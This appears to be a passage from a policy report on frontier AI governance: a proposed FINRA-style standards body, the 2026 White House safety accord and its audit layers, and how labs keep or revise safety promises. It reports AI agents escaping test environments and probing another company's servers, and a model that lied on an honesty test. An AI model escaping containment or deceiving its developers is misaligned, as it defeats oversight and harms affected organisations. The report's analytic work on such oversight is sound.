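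Nvidia would lose chip sales in a slowdown. It also benefits from having many developers as customers, because a few giant buyers can bargain harder and design their own chips. Huang therefore has a commercial interest in opposing the plan, though the public would also gain if more companies could build good models.

Neither company rejects all outside checks. Both signed the White House accord, in which companies agree to work with an external auditor or evaluator. Meta can choose that auditor and negotiate the terms, whereas a shared regulator could make demands that Meta had not agreed to.

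The White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to find consensus within the industry before the government got involved. This gave any large company that opposed regulation a reason to refuse to agree, since its refusal would also keep the government from getting involved. The three labs could attempt SAFA without that consensus.

### Four planned functions

SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release. Each lab negotiates separately with evaluators such as METR. A common standard could set how many days evaluators get, whether they see the final version of the model and what they may publish. This would make it harder for a lab to offer two days with an early version and then advertise that outsiders had tested its product. It is unclear from the known accounts whether SAFA would pay the testers, which matters because an evaluator that depends on one lab for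 its income has a reason to judge that lab's models leniently.

Another of SAFA's tasks is to write guidelines for reporting safety and security incidents. Labs now decide for themselves what to disclose beyond what the law requires. Tam explains in *United States: Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that California has required large developers to report critical incidents since January 2026. SAFA's guidelines could go further and include near misses, such as an agent that escapes its test environment but does no damage. It is not known whether the public, the government or only SAFA would receive the reports. If only SAFA received them, its members could learn from one another's incidents, but customers could not use the reports to choose a safer supplier.

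SAFA would also define what the labs' existing voluntary promises require in practice. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit evaluators with employee-like access. A measurable version might require that at least three evaluators can read training logs, enter the offices without an appointment and publish their findings without the company's approval. It would then be clear what counts as a breach. This could be SAFA's most valuable job, because many of the promises made so far are vague. It is also the job most likely to divide the founders, since each would want a definition that it already meets.

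Finally, SAFA would set qualifications for the auditors who assess models and labs. Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* reports that the White House accord neither names the auditors nor sets detailed standards for what they must test. Its signatories agreed to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to The Standard's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Unless SAFA moves very quickly, the labs will choose their first auditors before it has accredited anyone.

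Auditors need an independent body to judge them, and SAFA could have trouble finding enough experts with no ties to the labs or the auditors. One possible scientific adviser, Beth Barnes, runs METR, and as an adviser she would help set qualifications that METR might have to meet. Another, Paul Christiano, sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Both know the subject very well, and SAFA could keep them out of decisions that affected METR or OpenAI.

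### What the founders have not settled

The working group has not decided who must take part. SAFA would set the benchmarks that determine which models need an assessment. Li reports that the first round was not expected to include Meta or many developers of open models, though they might be added later if their models became capable enough. A body that begins with its three founders may be easier to launch, but it would leave out the developers the founders can least influence.

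Members also disagree on whether SAFA should test models itself. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, already does some of this work. Some members think CAISI lacks the resources to test frontier models thoroughly and want SAFA to add its own tests. CAISI has also had trouble keeping a leader. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Mullick, 2026, *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump’s AI safety chief*).

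SAFA could probably offer higher salaries and more computing power than a small government office, but CAISI does not depend on the labs for its budget and has easier access to classified information about threats. SAFA could run routine tests while CAISI checks a sample and handles national security. If SAFA replaced CAISI's tests, though, the labs would be paying for the only examination of their own models.

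The September accounts don't describe SAFA's enforcement powers either. Without penalties, SAFA would be closer to the Frontier Model Forum, which already publishes guidance, than to FINRA. One person who had worked with the Forum told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes create new organisations in response to public worry, and that this may not solve the problem.

### What makes FINRA work

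FINRA is a private non-profit funded by its members' fees. Constellation Research's *Is a FINRA-ish group the answer for frontier AI standards?* (2026) explains that FINRA writes and enforces rules for brokers, monitors trading for manipulation and licenses individuals. Most of its authority comes from the Securities Exchange Act and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that supervises it.

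| | FINRA | A purely private AI body |
|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Registered with the SEC, which can punish it for failing to enforce its rules | An ordinary association |
| Membership | Compulsory for almost every broker that deals with the public | Voluntary |
| New rules | Most need SEC approval after a period for public comment | The members or their board decide |
| Access to records | Members must hand over documents or risk losing the right to trade | Only what members have agreed to |
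| Penalties | Fines, suspension and expulsion | Fines under a contract, and expulsion |
| Effect of expulsion | The firm can't go on dealing with the public | The developer can keep selling its models |
| Appeals | To the SEC, then to a federal court | Whatever the bylaws provide |

FINRA's penalties work because membership is compulsory. A federal appeals court held in *Fiero v. FINRA* (2011) that FINRA cannot sue to collect its fines, but firms that want to stay in business still pay because they would otherwise lose the right to deal with the public. SAFA could write fines into its membership contract and sue for them, but a member that expected to break a rule could resign first.

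Membership in FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, was voluntary when the association registered in 1939. Congress gave brokers a reason to join by letting members deny outsiders the discounts they gave one another, and in 1983 it made membership compulsory for most of those who had stayed out. Hassabis's plan for AI also begins with voluntary tests and later makes them a legal requirement. But the association needed a statute even while membership was voluntary, and if the labs agreed to charge non-members more without a similar law, they could expect an antitrust lawsuit.

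The SEC also protects brokers and the public from FINRA. It can reject a rule that favors large firms over small ones, and it hears appeals from firms that FINRA has punished. In 2024, a federal appeals court stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine Securities until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. FINRA's bylaws require its board to have more public members than industry members. SAFA could copy that rule and create an appeals panel, but its founders might be able to abolish both whenever they wanted.

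Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues that self-regulatory organisations can play only a narrow role in governing AI. FINRA's record partly supports this. Years before Allen Stanford's business collapsed in 2009, FINRA had received warnings about his investment fraud, which cost customers billions of dollars. A committee set up by FINRA's board later found that staff had held back partly because they doubted that his certificates of deposit were securities and therefore within FINRA's authority. Similar doubts about what counts as a frontier model could lead SAFA to ignore a dangerous model.

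### Who else could enforce the standards?

Large customers could make certification valuable by refusing to buy uncertified models. If the five customers that supply a quarter of Anthropic's revenue all required a SAFA certificate, losing it could hurt the company more than most fines would. Each customer would be wise to decide this alone, because a joint refusal to buy might be an illegal boycott.

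Labs already accept such conditions for some products. In November, Anthropic and OpenAI joined an alliance led by the business software company ServiceNow, in which certain ready-made AI products must pass ServiceNow's certification, as The Paypers' *ServiceNow launches AI governance alliance with Stripe* reports. The rules cover matters such as identifying AI agents and keeping them within limits. A business cares about these because a badly behaved agent could delete its files, but it has much less reason to care whether the same model could help a stranger make a biological weapon. It may also be unable to switch suppliers if only two or three offer a good enough model.

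Insurers could charge less for certified models or refuse to cover uncertified ones. But an insurer cares only about losses it might have to pay. Suppose a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and the developer's policy pays at most $500 million. The expected damage is $100 million a year, but the insurer's share is only $500,000. The insurer might ask for a certificate but would not pay for inspections proportionate to the danger. A developer with enough cash could also go without insurance.

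Investors could make certification a condition of their next payment, but they could also waive it. A state law could give SAFA's standards more force than these buyers or funders could. Tam reports that Illinois will require annual independent audits of compliance from 2028. If the state accepted SAFA's accreditation as proof that an auditor was qualified, developers would have a legal reason to use SAFA's auditors even if they never joined SAFA. The state could also withdraw its recognition if SAFA lowered its standards, much as the SEC can discipline FINRA.

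### Would common standards protect the largest labs?

Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article, reports that David Sacks, who had already accused Anthropic of using regulation against smaller rivals, objected to Amodei's proposed law because its requirements are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". The same objection applies to a private certificate that customers treat as essential. If certification cost $20 million a year, a developer with $40 billion in revenue would spend 0.05% of it, while one with $50 million would spend 40%.

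Hassabis would exempt every model below the frontier. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind CEO Hassabis says "nobody in the world knows what happens next"*, this sidesteps the accusation that large companies want to hold back smaller ones. The exemption would help a start-up that adapts an older model, but not a small developer about to catch up with the leaders, because it would face the full cost just as it became a serious competitor.

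The exemption could also let dangerous models through. If SAFA raised its threshold as quickly as the best models improved, an open model four months behind them might avoid tests in May that an equally capable paid model had to pass in January. A fixed threshold would cover the open model, but over time it would also cover more small developers. So SAFA can't both spare small firms the cost of testing and test every model with dangerous abilities, unless somebody else pays.

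Common standards are meant to stop free riding, since no lab can win customers by skipping tests that every lab has to pass. But SAFA would initially exclude some of the companies most likely to gain from its members' caution, and a founding member that began losing customers to those companies could quit.

As long as SAFA is voluntary, outsiders can ignore it, so it probably won't do much to stop free riding or to harm small developers. It would do more of both if customers or legislators began to require its certificate. Small developers would then need a say in where the threshold is set. Hassabis's proposal gave open-source developers seats on the board, but the published accounts of SAFA don't mention any. Small developers would also need a fairer way to share the costs. FINRA already bases much of its member fees on revenue. If SAFA charged every developer 0.05% of revenue, one with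 $50 million in revenue would pay $25,000.

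## What changes when a government brokers the promises?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a one-page safety accord at the White House. Days earlier, news had broken that those three would start a standards body without federal oversight. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary, like the companies' private promises, but its text is public and officials later attached dates to it. (The administration now calls all AI "super intelligence".) Governments had brokered similar promises in 2023 and 2024.

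### The promises of 2023 and 2024

President Biden's administration announced the first set of promises in July 2023. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* lists seven signatories: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more companies joined that September, including Nvidia, IBM and Palantir, and Apple followed in 2024. *White House Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional AI Companies* (2023), a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, describes promises to test models before release, guard against hackers and disloyal staff, label AI-generated content and share information about risks. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #16* pointed out that most of these promises applied only to future models more powerful than any then available.

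In May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul hosted by South Korea and the United Kingdom. They included China's Zhipu AI and most of the large American developers. ETCentric's *Global Technology Companies Sign Pledge to Foster AI Safety* reports that each company would publish an outline of how it would measure the risks of its frontier models, and would not develop or deploy a model if it could not reduce those risks sufficiently. The promise was loose because each company chose its own threshold, but it did include a condition for stopping.

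| | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | White House Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories | 7, later 16 | 16 at first, from several continents | 6, all American |
| Main request | Test models before release, protect them and share information | Publish a safety framework | Set up four layers of controls and audits |
| When must a company stop? | No rule | When it can't reduce severe risks enough | No rule |
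| What must it publish? | Reports on its models' abilities and limits | The framework | Nothing |

The 2026 accord is stricter than its predecessors about who checks a company's safeguards, but it calls for less disclosure and omits the Seoul promise to stop.

### Four layers on one page

Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord almost in full. Each company agrees to four "layers of controls and audits":

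1. *Internal controls.* The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment. The controls should cover areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and ensure that models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. *An internal team.* Its staff check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. *An external auditor or evaluator.* Somebody independent of the company assesses whether the controls work.
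4. *An independent committee of the board.* Its directors oversee the whole arrangement, receive reports from the teams and auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test environment and starts probing another company's servers, as OpenAI's agents did in July. The internal controls should raise an alarm. If the alarm comes six hours late, the internal team should find out why and fix the alarm. The outside auditor might then stage a similar escape to test the fix, and the board committee would read the results. But the accord doesn't require the company to stop training, warn the victim or tell the government.

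The National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* notes that banks and listed companies already manage risk in a similar way. This kind of structure can outlast any particular model.

The audit's weakness is that the auditor has to judge whether the controls "are operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. If a lab designs a monitor to catch half of all hacking attempts, the monitor would pass by catching half. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, told the BBC that the accord lets companies "define what counts as safety", according to MercoPress' *Trump and six tech companies sign a voluntary artificial intelligence safety accord* (2026).

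The phrase "auditor or evaluator" gives companies another choice. An evaluator such as METR tests the models themselves, while an auditor may only check whether staff follow the company's procedures. A company could probably satisfy the third layer with an auditor who never used its model.

The companies also promise to "meet regularly to establish standards and best practices" (quoted in CNA's *Trump releases AI accord with tech executives*), but they do not promise to publish what they decide. They write, "Over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations," and add that they are committed to the controls and audits whether or not a law requires them.

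### Who signed and who did not

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI. Later official statements list xAI under its parent company, SpaceX. Greg Brockman signed for OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, was speaking at its developer conference that day.

The most notable absentees are Amazon and Microsoft. Both signed in 2023 and at Seoul, and both sit on the board of the Frontier Model Forum. They develop their own models and sell access to other companies' models through their cloud services. It is unclear whether the White House invited them. The accord describes duties for companies "training and deploying" frontier models. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) notes that far more companies deploy such models than train them, and that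 it remains to be seen whether those deployers will adopt the accord.

No Chinese or European developer signed either. An American president could hardly have expected Chinese companies to accept his accord, but their absence gives the six signatories a ready reason to go back on it if a Chinese rival catches up.

### The December deadlines

On 3 December, officials from the administration's AI task force met representatives of the six companies and set the first dates. The table below follows the White House's statement as Reuters quoted it in a report carried by CNA (2026). Its verbs are the administration's wording for what the companies accepted.

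| Step | Verb | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team | "agreed" | 31 December 2026 |
| Hire an external auditor | "agreed" | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | "agreed" | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | "committed" | 31 January 2027 |
| Have the board committee meet to review compliance with the accord | "will aim to" | 31 January 2027 |

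A company that has no auditor on 1 January will have broken a promise, because "agreed" and "committed" both express promises. "Will aim to" expresses only an intention, so a company whose board committee first meets in March can say that it tried. The weakest wording therefore applies to the directors, who can overrule a chief executive.

Some of the firmer promises also require little. A company can announce a process for controls in December and have no working controls until much later. The phrase "minimum internal standards" could mean one minimum for all six companies or a separate minimum that each company sets for itself, and the word "internal" suggests the second.

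The deadlines are also in an odd order. Each company has to hire its auditor a month before it needs standards for the controls the auditor will assess. The board committees are to review compliance by the day those standards are due. None of the reported deadlines is for an auditor's first report, so a company could meet all five before an outsider has assessed any of its controls.

Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) cites Semafor's judgement that the meeting "adds heft" to a nonbinding accord. That judgement is fair, because in September a company could have indefinitely put off hiring an auditor without breaking its promise.

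### How binding is it?

The December dates make the accord fairly specific. On 1 January, a journalist can ask each company to name its auditor and report any refusal. But the most important duties are still vague, because nobody has defined a "robust" control or an "independent" auditor. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord doesn't establish a common auditor or specify a single testing method. If Google's auditor spent three months attacking Google's models while Meta's spent a week reading documents, both companies would have complied, but a customer couldn't compare the results.

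Outsiders can't verify much beyond whether a company has hired an auditor. The companies need not publish the audits or send them to the government, and the accord gives no federal agency the job of supervising them, as the National Law Review points out. Each company also chooses and pays its own auditor, so the auditor has a reason to be lenient.

The accord sets no penalty for a breach. In the earlier payoff model, restraint depended on the probability of detection multiplied by the penalty. An auditor who reports only to the company's board may find many breaches, but the findings deter nobody outside the board unless they reach customers, investors or a regulator who can act on them.

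Any signatory can stop complying without breaking a law, but it would have to do so publicly, after its leader had signed a document beside the president. That probably makes leaving more embarrassing than quietly letting a private understanding lapse.

Outsiders can enforce the accord slightly more than its critics suggest. Nobody can sue a company for failing to set up the four layers. But if a company tells its customers that an independent auditor checks its safeguards when none does, the FTC could pursue it for deception. Shareholders of a listed signatory might sue over a similar claim in its financial reports. Both routes depend on a false statement, so a company that openly dismissed its auditor would be safe from them unless a state law required the audit.

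### What the White House added

Publicity is the clearest difference from the private coalitions. Trump posted the accord on his social network the same day, whereas the Frontier Model Forum has never published its members' agreement on sharing information. But government involvement does not guarantee openness. Officials had met OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others at the White House in early August to clear up confusion about how the government would treat frontier models. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reported that the administration kept its rules private and that smaller developers objected.

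The White House also recruited companies that the labs could not. Zuckerberg and Huang had publicly opposed a shared regulator, yet both signed the accord. The accord added little to what Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised or done, since both had safety committees and were working with METR. Meta and Nvidia had made no comparable promise to admit embedded evaluators, so the third layer may have changed more for them. They probably signed because the accord committed them to much less than a regulator would. In a post quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Zuckerberg called the accord "a significant positive step".

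A government task force now has the job of following up with the companies. Trump announced it, as the Super Intelligence Force, five days after the signing, and it later set the deadlines. Its four leaders, according to Crowell & Moring, are Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, a senior defence official; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office and was previously a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The task force adopted a charter in mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). Private coalitions have no equivalent, so when the founders of the proposed standards body let their target dates slip, no official can summon them to explain.

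The task force could supply a penalty that the accord lacks. In June the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models by restricting their export, and it could threaten a signatory with the same restriction. But officials could use this threat against a company they disliked and spare a worse offender. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, calls Amodei a "MAGA bogeyman", which is one reason to doubt that the White House would treat all six alike.

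Both sides gained political cover. An executive who spends money on audits can tell shareholders that the president asked for them, and the president can answer public alarm about AI without asking Congress for a law. At the December meeting, both sides repeated the government's view that recent discoveries by AI companies posed no "immediate and widespread threat" to encryption. That view may well be correct, but a company that depends on officials' goodwill would find it awkward to disagree in public.

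The accord offers much less legal protection. Crowell & Moring warn that regular meetings on standards may raise antitrust concerns, and the president's signature does not remove them. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved their conduct. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity because they had not followed the specific procedure Congress had set for obtaining it. Ferguson's seat on the task force may make an FTC lawsuit over these meetings less likely, but private plaintiffs can sue without his approval.

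### Does the accord prevent a law or prepare one?

Those who think the accord holds back regulation can cite its sponsors' descriptions of it. Trump praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing", and Basu reports that David Sacks, his AI adviser, treated the accord as if the job were done. In June, Trump had ordered a voluntary system in which the government would examine frontier models before release. Crowell & Moring think the accord moved away from that approach, since the companies' own auditors do the checking. MercoPress notes that the accord also fits Trump's position at the United Nations the week before, when he rejected Britain's call for common global standards.

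The sentence on future law is also weaker than the announcement that accompanied the first commitments. In July 2023 the Biden administration said it was preparing an executive order and would pursue bipartisan legislation. The 2026 text says only that a law "may make sense" over time. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes Washington as considering whether to give the accord legal force. If that description is based only on the "may make sense" sentence, the evidence of a plan is weak.

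The opposing view is that the accord builds the structure a law would need. Amodei, who wants a law, called it "a start". The National Law Review suggests that the accord may matter more as a model for regulation than as a regulation. Congress could require the same four layers and let a regulator set minimum standards for auditors, tests and reports. Legislators are already working with similar ideas. Crowell & Moring report that the FRONTIER Act, a bill before Congress, includes internal risk management, strong corporate governance and independent evaluation, and that California has created a process for validating AI auditors. A company that already pays for an auditor has less to lose from a law requiring one, and may want its competitors to pay for one too.

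Earlier promises give some support to both sides. California has required large developers to publish safety frameworks since January 2026, which turns much of the Seoul promise into law. The requirement was probably easier to pass because the companies had already written such frameworks. The federal record is less encouraging. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government, but Congress never made that duty law, and Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025.

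The accord would do most to prevent regulation if Congress used it as a reason to override state laws. A federal law that cancelled the audits Illinois will require from 2028, and relied on the accord instead, would replace a compulsory audit with a voluntary one. Congress could also use the accord as a first draft of regulation, by copying its four layers into a statute with penalties and public reports. The signatories' lobbying on the FRONTIER Act should show which outcome they want. The bill will lapse if it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January, so its sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

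The Super Intelligence Force must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its creation, by about 1 February 2027. That is a day after the last of the December deadlines. By then officials should know whether the six companies have hired auditors, but they may not have an audit to read.

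## Do the companies keep their promises?

Judging by what they publish, AI companies kept about half of the promises they made to the White House in 2023. Most of the companies that joined the 2024 Seoul commitments have published a safety framework, a policy that says which safeguards a model needs if it has certain dangerous abilities. Some of the largest developers later weakened theirs. California now requires large developers to follow their published frameworks but lets them rewrite those frameworks.

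### Scores for the White House promises

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, by Jennifer Wang and three co-authors, is the most detailed measurement. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each copied from the text, such as whether a company has a programme to detect insider threats. They searched what the 16 signatories had published by the end of 2024, and two of them independently scored every company on every indicator. The two agreed in 76% of the 480 cases, and the whole team settled the rest.

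The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, and Apple came last with 13%. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum took the top six places and averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. This doesn't show that the Forum made its members more careful, because they also have the most staff working on safety and the most reason to publish safety reports.

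Companies did worst on protecting their model weights, which a thief could run without any of the developer's safeguards. Eleven of the 16 scored zero. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft did best, each meeting two of the three indicators. The paper gives the average as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, but only 17% fits the individual scores.

The highest average, 92%, was for watermarking and other ways to label AI-generated images and sound. Many companies received credit by default because they make no image or audio models. All 16 companies met the indicator on reporting what their models can do, which also helps them advertise those models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public safety information with the government.

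These scores measure public disclosure. Wang and her co-authors gave a zero whenever they found no public evidence, although the companies had promised to publish reports under only one of the eight commitments. A company that guards its model weights well but keeps the details secret would score zero, while another could earn a point for a policy that its staff ignore. Meta got the point for protecting children because it works with Thorn, a child-safety charity, even though the authors note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents it from detecting some abuse. Real compliance could therefore be well above or below 53%.

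### Who published a framework after Seoul?

The Seoul signatories had until 10 February 2025 to publish their frameworks. Sixteen companies signed at first and four joined later. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists what they published, and the table compares a version from just after the deadline with one from December 2025.

| | Early 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Published a framework | 11, including a draft by xAI | 12, after Nvidia published one |
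| Published something narrower | IBM and Samsung | IBM and Samsung |
| Published no framework | 7 | 6: 01.AI, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu |

The deadline seems to have pushed companies to publish their frameworks, since only one more did so in the following ten months. Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no full framework in mid-2026.

A published document may not contain what the company promised. The Midas Project (2025), a non-profit that monitors AI companies, checked the original 16 signatories against each part of the promise and found that ten had fallen short by the deadline. It gave six of them an F, and the highest grade, a B−, went to Anthropic. METR lists Meta as having published a document, but the Midas Project counted it among the ten. The group also judged every company's risk thresholds to be vague, including those of OpenAI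 and Microsoft.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere scored lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%, so most of them could have done much better with methods that a competitor already used, even if it is unfair to hold AI companies to the standards of much older industries.

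The newest broad ranking is the summer edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public material and a questionnaire. The grades cover evidence up to 3 June, so they do not reflect the July attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic came first with a C+. According to *AI 기업, 개발 매몰돼 안전은 후퇴* (민, 2026), OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C and Meta got a D+. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed.

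The institute is not a neutral examiner, since it organised the 2023 open letter that called for a pause in AI development. Its evidence was also incomplete. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the questionnaire, and that group includes all three companies that failed. Those three may have poor safeguards, or good ones that they did not describe. Mistral said the criteria did not suit its approach to developing models.

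### Did developers follow their own frameworks?

No outsider is known to have fully audited a frontier developer's compliance with its own framework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that such an audit would need secure access to non-public information, which few outsiders have. Most of the evidence comes from watchdogs that compare frameworks with what companies publish when they release a model. Gallagher describes three such cases for the Midas Project in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*.

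xAI's promise is the easiest to judge. In August 2025 the company adopted a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time on that test. xAI said the limit did not apply because the model was designed for programming, but this is a weak excuse, since a dishonest programming agent could conceal what it had done to a customer's software.

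Google had promised to run new safety evaluations whenever an update brought a "material increase in performance". On 12 February 2026 it released a version of Gemini's Deep Think mode that scored 84.6% on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for the earlier Gemini 3 Pro. Google first said the existing evaluations covered the update, then added that it had run more. It published new results a week later, when it released Gemini 3.1 Pro. If Google ran the additional tests before the Deep Think release, it may have kept its promise to test, but users could not have known that at the time.

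OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex the same month, its first model to be rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework required a model with that rating to have safeguards against deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that it needed these safeguards only if the model could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed the model could not, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure this. It also called the framework's wording "ambiguous", though several outside experts thought it was clear.

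A company that writes a rule, interprets it and measures whether it applies can usually find a reading that permits the launch. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter rules, so it may favor a reading that forbids it. An independent body could have settled the dispute before the release, but none had the authority.

### Changing a promise before breaking it

Companies can also revise a commitment that has become inconvenient. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of seven companies' safety frameworks. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 230 (75%) were weakened, removed or moved to another document.

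Zhu checked whether a reader of a company's own account of a revision would learn that a particular commitment had changed, and in which direction. For 64% of the changes in revisions that came with such an account, the reader would not. The share was 70% for weakened commitments and 52% for strengthened ones. The companies had described about half of these unclear changes in general terms and had not mentioned the rest. Google DeepMind, for example, had defined one threshold for AI-assisted research as a marked acceleration, "e.g. 2x", over the rates of 2020–2024. It dropped the number and the dates in a revision that it said had "sharpened" its levels.

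Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to help classify the changes, and no one else checked the results. Zhu also counted a commitment as weaker if a company tightened one part of it and loosened another, but the share is still 70% without those cases. A company can weaken the text of a commitment without reducing protection, for example by dropping a test that no longer gives useful information. Still, after most revisions, outsiders have less to hold a company to.

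### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023. Its central promise had the form "if a model can do X, we will have safeguard Y in place, or we will pause". The company dropped the general duty to pause in version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026.

| | Version 2.2 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| A model becomes dangerous before the safeguards are ready | Anthropic must pause | No general duty to pause |
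| Abilities that may need stronger safeguards | Anthropic must keep a list | No duty to keep one |
| Security audits | Part of the policy | Moved to a separate compliance document |

Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause development if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The leading developers are usually too close together for any of them to have such a lead, so Anthropic will normally have a competitive reason to continue.

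By Zhu's count, Anthropic weakened, removed or moved 56 commitments in this revision and strengthened four. It also added 26, many of them in a new system of safety roadmaps and published risk reports. Anthropic is the only developer that normally publishes a marked-up copy showing every change to its policy, but it did not publish one for version 3.0. It openly explained why it had loosened its commitments, but readers had to compare the two texts to find many of the changes.

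Anthropic's reasons concern measurement and competition. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If Anthropic's testers concluded that a model had crossed a threshold, the company might have to stop while its competitors carried on. Karnofsky did not think the pressure had led to any unreasonable decisions. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead".

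In July 2024 Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient, because the investors and cloud companies that pay for training would not tolerate a long delay. After the revision, the AI Safety Index's experts called the retreat by Anthropic and other developers a "moving goalpost" and recommended that Anthropic restore the pause.

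Karnofsky identified a real flaw in the old policy, but Anthropic could instead have fixed it by letting an external evaluator decide whether a model had crossed the threshold. Its own staff would then no longer have been under pressure to find that it had not. This would not have solved the problem of competition that Kaplan raised. In November Anthropic postponed a training run although it had no duty to do so. The company may therefore be as cautious as before, but it would not have broken its policy by going ahead.

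### OpenAI's clause about rivals

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, published in December 2023, allowed the company to release only models whose risk was "medium" or lower after safeguards. The second version, published in April 2025, allows the release of more dangerous models with sufficient safeguards. It also lets OpenAI adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

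To use the clause, OpenAI must first confirm that the risks in the world have really changed, and must say publicly that it is making an adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. OpenAI has not publicly announced any use of the clause.

OpenAI reasons that if anyone can already get dangerous help from another company's model, strict limits on its own would drive away customers and protect few people. But the last condition, that OpenAI remain more protective than its rival, allows a large reduction in safeguards. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95% of requests for help with a weapon and a rival's block 60%. OpenAI could drop to 70% and still meet the condition. A second dangerous model also gives an attacker another chance when the first one refuses.

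The clause works badly if several companies have one. After a single careless release, a second developer could relax its safeguards, and a third could cite both to relax its own, each judging that its own step added little to the total risk. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own, and that some made their promises depend on what competitors do.

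OpenAI would also struggle to apply the clause fairly. It would have to compare its safeguards with those of rivals whose practices it can't fully see, and it would have a commercial reason to assume the worst about them.

### How a promise acquires legal force

A company doesn't have to promise anything about safety, but once it does, several laws may apply to what it has said.

| Route | What the company must have done | Who can sue | What it can lose |
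|---|---|---|---|
| Federal consumer law | Misled customers about something that matters to them | The FTC | Usually an order to stop, with fines for breaking it |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Acted unlawfully, unfairly or deceptively in business | The attorney general, some local prosecutors, and people who lost money | An order to change, repayment, and up to $2,500 per violation in a public case |
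| Securities law | Misled investors about something important | The SEC and investors | Fines or damages |
| California's SB 53 | Broken its own published framework, or misled people about its compliance | The attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |

Consumer law works best against precise statements about the present. If a company says it tests every model in an isolated environment but doesn't, a regulator can prove the statement false. A statement like "We aim to develop AI responsibly" is almost impossible to disprove, so the law may encourage companies to make vaguer promises. The law also rarely helps once a company has openly dropped its promise, as with the White House accord.

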